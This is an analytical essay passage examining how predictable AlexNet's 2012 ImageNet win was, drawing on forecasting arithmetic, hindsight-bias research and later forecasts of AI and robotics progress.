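The claim that nobody expected the result holds for the size of the win. For the rest, it depends on whom one asks.

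Speech researchers who worked on deep networks were surprised in 2010 and 2011 by results on their own data. Error rates on Switchboard fell by a third, which gave them reason to think that deep networks might also improve image recognition, though none of them left a written prediction.

Neural-network researchers expected to win at image recognition eventually. Hsu, the museum curator, writes that Sutskever believed neural networks would perform better with more data, and saw ImageNet as the chance to show it. This account dates from 2025, after that belief had made Sutskever famous, but his actions support it, because in 2011 he talked Krizhevsky into a project that took about a year. That is good evidence that he thought a strong result was likely enough to be worth the effort, but not that he had a specific figure in mind. LeCun reportedly said "This is proof" after the talk in Florence,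 according to Cade Metz's book, as quoted by Understanding AI, which suggests that he too already believed in the approach.

The winning method surprised vision researchers. Fei-Fei Li had bet her career on the idea that more data would help, so she had been hoping for an improvement on ImageNet. But after the small gains of 2011 she had begun to wonder whether she was wrong, and she did not expect a neural network to prove her right. In her memoir, quoted by Understanding AI, she compares the neural network to a "dusty artifact" behind velvet ropes in a museum. She wrote the memoir long afterward and may have chosen the image to improve the story, so her travel plans are better evidence of her surprise. She had a baby at home in California and had meant to skip the workshop in Florence, but she flew there when she saw the results.

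Other vision researchers were surprised but not converted. Hsu writes that the veterans in the room were not convinced, while the former sceptic in Communications of the ACM, who was there, remembers that everyone was impressed. The two accounts are compatible, because the debate the former sceptic describes was about whether the result would hold up elsewhere. People asked whether the method would also work for object detection, and whether other laboratories could reproduce such delicate training. Both believers and sceptics set out to test this. Ross Girshick and his colleagues soon adapted AlexNet to detection by first picking out image regions likely to contain an object, and got the best results yet on PASCAL VOC, one of the datasets the sceptics trusted. On this account, the evidence was clear within a year or two.

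People outside these fields had the least warning. Lee took an introductory AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008, in the building where Li's team was assembling ImageNet. The lecture and textbook left him with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Another commenter on his article in Understanding AI, who had spent more than 30 years in symbolic AI, writes that the boom surprised him because he had never thought neural networks could do more than recognise characters.

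## How do the omissions bias conclusions about how predictable AI progress is?

Whether AlexNet's win was predictable depends on who was predicting and what they were trying to predict. A speech researcher who had seen the Switchboard results had much more reason to expect it than a student in an introductory AI course.

A forecast can be about the method (a deep network will win), the date (it will win in 2012) or the size (it will win by ten points). The same distinction applies to current systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a panel under Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, notes that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. Its example is that language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Someone who extrapolated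 average scores could have predicted the overall trend correctly and still been wrong about addition.

### A worked example

Information theory offers a simple measure of surprise. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and the event happens, then

surprise = −log₂ p

in units called bits. A coin that lands heads is worth one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. In the following invented example, three forecasters estimate the chance that a deep network will win the 2012 ImageNet contest.

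| What the forecaster knows | Chance of a deep-network win | Surprise when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 and 2011 contests | 2% | 5.6 bits |
| Also the speech results and IDSIA's wins | 15% | 2.7 bits |
| Also the Toronto team's July 2012 paper | 50% | 1.0 bit |

Readers of the overnight-success story get only the information in the top row. They may conclude that nobody could have predicted the win, but the story shows only that someone with so little information couldn't have.

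The rise from 2% to 15% depends on an assumption about the evidence. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | deep network about to win) / P(evidence | not about to win)

To move the odds from 2:98 to 15:85, the forecaster must believe that the speech and IDSIA results were about 8.6 times as likely if a deep network was about to win ImageNet as if it wasn't.

A sceptic could reasonably choose a lower value for the fraction. According to a passage from Cade Metz's book in Understanding AI, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, but neural networks then did badly on larger and more complex images. Someone who remembered this would expect more successes on small, simple images whether or not success on photographs followed. If the fraction is only 3, the estimate rises from 2% to about 6%, and the surprise is 4.1 bits.

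### Which way each omission pushes

Leaving out speech recognition and IDSIA makes progress look less predictable than it was. It also leads forecasters to look for early signs in the wrong place. The ImageNet results contained no hint of a deep-network win until July 2012, but there had been hints in neighbouring tasks since 2009. Those hints pointed to the method but gave little indication of when it would win.

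Without the decades of incremental work, progress looks like a few leaps with nothing in between. This affects estimates of when the next leap will come. A common rule for rare events, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of one in the next year at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

after k such events in n years. If a forecaster looks back over 20 years and counts no leaps, the answer is 1/22, or 4.5%. Counting AlexNet as a leap makes it 2/22, or 9.1%. The forecast doubles because of one decision about how to classify a scaled-up version of a 1998 network.

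The previous edition of Bengio's report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes sudden, broad improvements in algorithms as rare, and as hard to forecast from past trends because there is so little data on them. It adds that a conceptual breakthrough might take many years to produce results, since some innovations help more at large scale and developers have to adapt them to existing hardware. The history of convolutional networks fits this description. LeCun's group was training them with backpropagation in 1989, and it took another 23 years for one to win a contest on large photographs. The overnight-success story treats the invention and its later success as one event, which leaves out the years when a forecaster could have noticed anything.

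Leaving out the dataset builders also makes progress look less predictable than it was, because it hides an input that people could have tracked. ImageNet's size was public from 2009, and LeCun's group had written in 1998 that the advantage of neural networks would grow with the size of databases. Someone who knew both facts could have forecast that, if a shortage of labelled images was holding neural networks back, their prospects had just improved.

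Still, it is easier to know which inputs to watch in retrospect. Tiny Images had more pictures than ImageNet but led to no comparable result. Use of Nvidia's CUDA software was another obvious input to track, but downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted by Understanding AI. A forecaster who followed that number would have become less optimistic about GPU computing just as deep networks trained on GPUs were starting to win.

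Keeping only the winners, by contrast, makes progress look more predictable than it was, because it suggests that listening to the people who refuse to give up is enough. Lee's three visionaries all persisted despite criticism, but he picked them because they had turned out to be right. Suppose that 200 researchers each spend 20 years on an unfashionable idea and four of them succeed. A historian who interviews those four will find that they were all stubborn, and may miss that only 2% of the stubborn researchers succeeded.

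A fair test has to choose people before the outcome is known, as Bao and colleagues did in their study of careers. They found that persistence was associated with fewer citations after 2012, when the field changed. Before then, it made practically no difference to citations (a coefficient of −0.002, with a standard error of 0.046).

Persistence in this sense is not quite stubbornness, and the measure counts researchers as having moved if they applied deep learning to a problem they had always worked on. But the result is evidence against persistence as a general rule. Bao and colleagues also found that successful researchers and members of established teams adapted more slowly. That is a reason to be cautious about asking a field's most successful members whether its methods are about to change, although people can foresee a change and still be slow to act on it.

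### Forecasts built on 2012

Lee's article in Understanding AI draws two opposite lessons from AlexNet. The leading AI companies train ever larger models on ever more data, which he calls a straightforward application of what happened in 2012. He then wonders whether the better lesson is to distrust conventional wisdom, which now favors scaling. Writing in 2024, he saw at least a chance that scaling would stop producing much progress within a few years, and that the field would then need "a new generation of stubborn nonconformists".

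AlexNet fits both lessons, "scale up" and "distrust conventional wisdom", so it can't be used to choose between them. The case for scale is stronger, since AlexNet was largely a 1998 design with a thousand times as many weights. However, the losing teams had the same 1.2 million training images. More data helped the method that could use it, and a forecaster in 2011 couldn't have worked out from "scale up" which method that was. "Distrust conventional wisdom" wouldn't have identified it either, because there are always many unconventional ideas. A reader's comment on the article suggests a third lesson, based on Brian Arthur's theory that new technologies are new combinations of old ones. This describes AlexNet accurately, but seven components allow 120 combinations of two or more, and most of them are presumably useless.

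*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and takes this as a sign of how hard AI is to forecast. Its evidence includes a 2021 contest in which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on two difficult benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Progress was faster than they expected. In a follow-up, their forecasts for 2023 were again too low, and those of machine-learning experts were further off.

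The word "consistently" weakens the inference. The average squared error of a set of forecasts has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far forecasts miss on average in one direction, and variance is how widely the misses scatter around that average. If forecasts are always too low by a similar amount, the next forecaster can correct for it by raising their forecast, so only the variance makes progress hard to predict. Steinhardt's contests are evidence of a bias that people might correct, though two contests are too few to show that it is stable. AlexNet doesn't help estimate the bias, because no numerical forecast of the 2012 result is known.

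In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, isn't necessarily far off even if it needs a new paradigm. Some people dismiss concern about AGI because they assume that it is. Alexander says the question is how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. He supports this with a list of landmarks on the way to language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

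The 2010 date fits the speech results and IDSIA's work better than 2012 would. But a reader who treats the list as a timetable will see gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, and may expect the next landmark almost at once. Most of that pattern comes from the omissions. Adding Fukushima's convolutional network (1979), the popularising of backpropagation (1986), LSTM (1995) and layer-by-layer pre-training (2006) cuts the longest gap from 43 years to 12. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the gaps, and the fuller history supports a modest version of it, which is that a method can go from a minority interest to the standard in a few years, even if its parts have been around for decades.

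Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects much more abrupt progress. He thinks a new kind of AI, based on how the brain learns, will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to far beyond human ability within two years. He guesses this will take no more than 30 person-years of research, and computing power comparable to a single gaming GPU. His main argument is that the human brain proves such a method exists. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, and gives wheels on suitcases as one of his few examples.

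Readers who know the overnight-success story may find Byrnes's forecast easier to believe because it too has a small group, cheap hardware and a neglected method, though he doesn't rest this argument on AlexNet. The comparison holds only in part. Three people with two consumer graphics cards did overtake the field, but banks had been using their method to read cheques since the 1990s, and it had won contests the year before. So AlexNet is a poor precedent for a jump that skips the useful stages in between. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long run of small improvements in language models comes from their reliance on data and computing power, a reliance that brain-like AI would not share. If he is right, the history of deep learning is weak evidence about his forecast either way.

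Writers on robotics look for a similar turning point, usually under a newer name. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* puts the field's "GPT-3 moment" in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that also controlled a robot. The article covers the run-up well, describing a predecessor with only 35 million parameters and calling the combination of language models and robots an obvious direction for Google. But it claims that the potential of language models was clear in 2020 to "those who knew where to look". Only forecasts made in 2020 could support that claim, because it is easy to identify the right places to look in hindsight.

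In August 2026, Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, thought the "ChatGPT moment" of robotics could take a decade to arrive. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, he changed his estimate to one or two years, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*. His test is whether robots can complete 80% of their tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments on voice or text commands alone. He is inferring progress in robots from progress in language models, as someone in 2011 could have inferred progress in images from progress in speech. There is also some direct evidence, since a Stanford laboratory used Astra to control a Unitree robot that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen. But that is one demonstration, and Wang sells robots, so cutting his estimate this much looks like a large response to it.

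### Making 2012 look inevitable

Correcting the overnight-success story can lead to the opposite error. Huxiu's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026), an eighty-year history of AI on a Chinese business site, rejects the idea that AI arrived suddenly or that a few heroes invented it. It attributes each breakthrough to separate conditions maturing at the same time. By its account, algorithms, data and computing power crossed a threshold together in 2012.

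The theory that deep learning won because conditions had matured is a better description than the story of the bedroom genius, but it doesn't explain the date. By 2010 researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs, ImageNet was public and its annual contest had begun, yet hand-designed features won in both 2010 and 2011. The theory would have fitted a deep-network win in either year just as well. If the only way to tell when conditions were mature enough is to see when somebody won, nobody could have used the theory to predict the win.

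Hindsight bias makes such explanations feel stronger than they are. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that said one of the outcomes had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four had false information.

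| Outcome of the war | Average probability, no outcome given | Average probability, told it happened | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 times |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 times |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 times |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 times |

The students thought the passage pointed towards whichever outcome they believed had happened. The same was true of all 24 outcomes that Fischhoff reported to students across four events. Students' probability estimates for the reported outcome rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its odds rose, which matters for a result as unexpected as AlexNet's.

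Fischhoff then tested whether people could set aside their knowledge of an outcome. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students guessed what students without the information had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. To judge fairly what vision researchers "should have known" in 2011, people have to set aside what they know in the same way.

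The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this fact 4.28 when they didn't know the result, 5.78 when they thought the British had won and 4.11 when they thought the Gurkhas had. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A historian listing the precursors of AlexNet is like the students who thought the British had won. IDSIA's traffic-sign result looks like an obvious signal now, but if another Fisher vector system had won the 2012 contest, it might look like one more success on an easy task.

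Fischhoff acknowledges that people can learn from an outcome, so part of a higher estimate may be justified. AlexNet's win, for example, was evidence that large convolutional networks suited photographs. The bias is in believing that one would have known this without seeing the result. Attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failed ones. Both failed studies added a test for depressive symptoms and have very similar titles, so they may describe the same project.

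In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that hindsight bias could, in the extreme, lead to "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full ...". Someone who decides that AlexNet was bound to win will be overconfident that they can recognise the next such result in advance.

### What else looked promising?

One remedy is to list the approaches that looked promising before October 2012, including those that didn't win. The table does this for image recognition.

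| Approach | Reason for optimism | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors on hand-designed features | Won the 2011 ImageNet contest | Similar systems did slightly worse in 2012 |
| Layer-by-layer pre-training without labels | The first record-setting speech networks used it | AlexNet left it out, and image researchers soon stopped needing it |
| Huge networks trained on unlabelled images | Google's 16,000-processor network did 70% better than earlier methods on 22,000 categories | AlexNet won using labelled images and two graphics cards |
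| Using the hierarchy of categories in WordNet | ImageNet's makers had shown that it improved classification | Few researchers had taken it up by 2017 |
| Convolutional networks trained on labelled images | IDSIA had won contests with them | Won in 2012 |

With no further information, a forecaster could have given each approach a 20% chance, close to the 15% in the worked example. That would have been too high for some and perhaps too low for Fisher vectors, which had just won the same contest. The approaches in the table were also chosen in hindsight, and the table probably omits some that have since been forgotten. "Did not win" refers only to image recognition in 2012. Training on unlabelled data, for example, later became central to language systems.

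Still, the table makes the precursors look like a less clear guide to what came next. IDSIA's wins were a real signal, but other results that were just as public pointed in different directions. Google's result pointed towards enormous networks and unlabelled data, and it came from a company with far more money than anyone in Toronto. A forecaster who had followed deep learning closely might well have picked the right family of methods but the wrong method within it.

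### The case that it was still a surprise

Even with the omitted history restored, there is a good case that AlexNet's win was surprising. Later statements are weak evidence for this. Bao and colleagues, for example, write that mainstream machine learning researchers largely failed to anticipate the shift, but they rely on a 2018 survey called *The History Began from AlexNet*. The other contestants' behaviour is better evidence because it dates from before the result.

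Five other teams entered the 2012 classification contest. None of them entered a deep network, although they could read the speech papers and IDSIA's papers and had the most to gain from a correct forecast. Either they missed the evidence or they judged that switching wasn't worth it. They may still have given deep networks some chance, since Krizhevsky had needed about a year and a team that changed course in late 2011 might not have finished in time. But they did not act as if they expected a deep network to win.

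The omitted history also does little to make the size of the win more predictable. Suppose all three forecasters in the invented example think that a deep network, if it wins, has a 5% chance of winning by as much as AlexNet did. For the forecaster who knew only the earlier contests, the whole result has a probability of 2% × 5% = 0.1%, or 10.0 bits of surprise. Knowing about speech and IDSIA reduces this to 7.1 bits, and also knowing about the July paper reduces it to 5.3, which is still more than half of the original surprise. The 5% is a guess, but a low number is reasonable because AI Impacts put the result three to six years ahead of the contest's short trend, and the Toronto team's own lead in July was less than half of its final one.

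The July paper also shows that the result could easily have been different. Without dropout, the Toronto network did worse than the 2010 winner. If the team had entered that version in 2011, it would probably have lost. Vision researchers would then have had a direct test of deep networks on large photographs to weigh against the speech and traffic-sign results, and a sensible forecast for 2012 would have been less optimistic.
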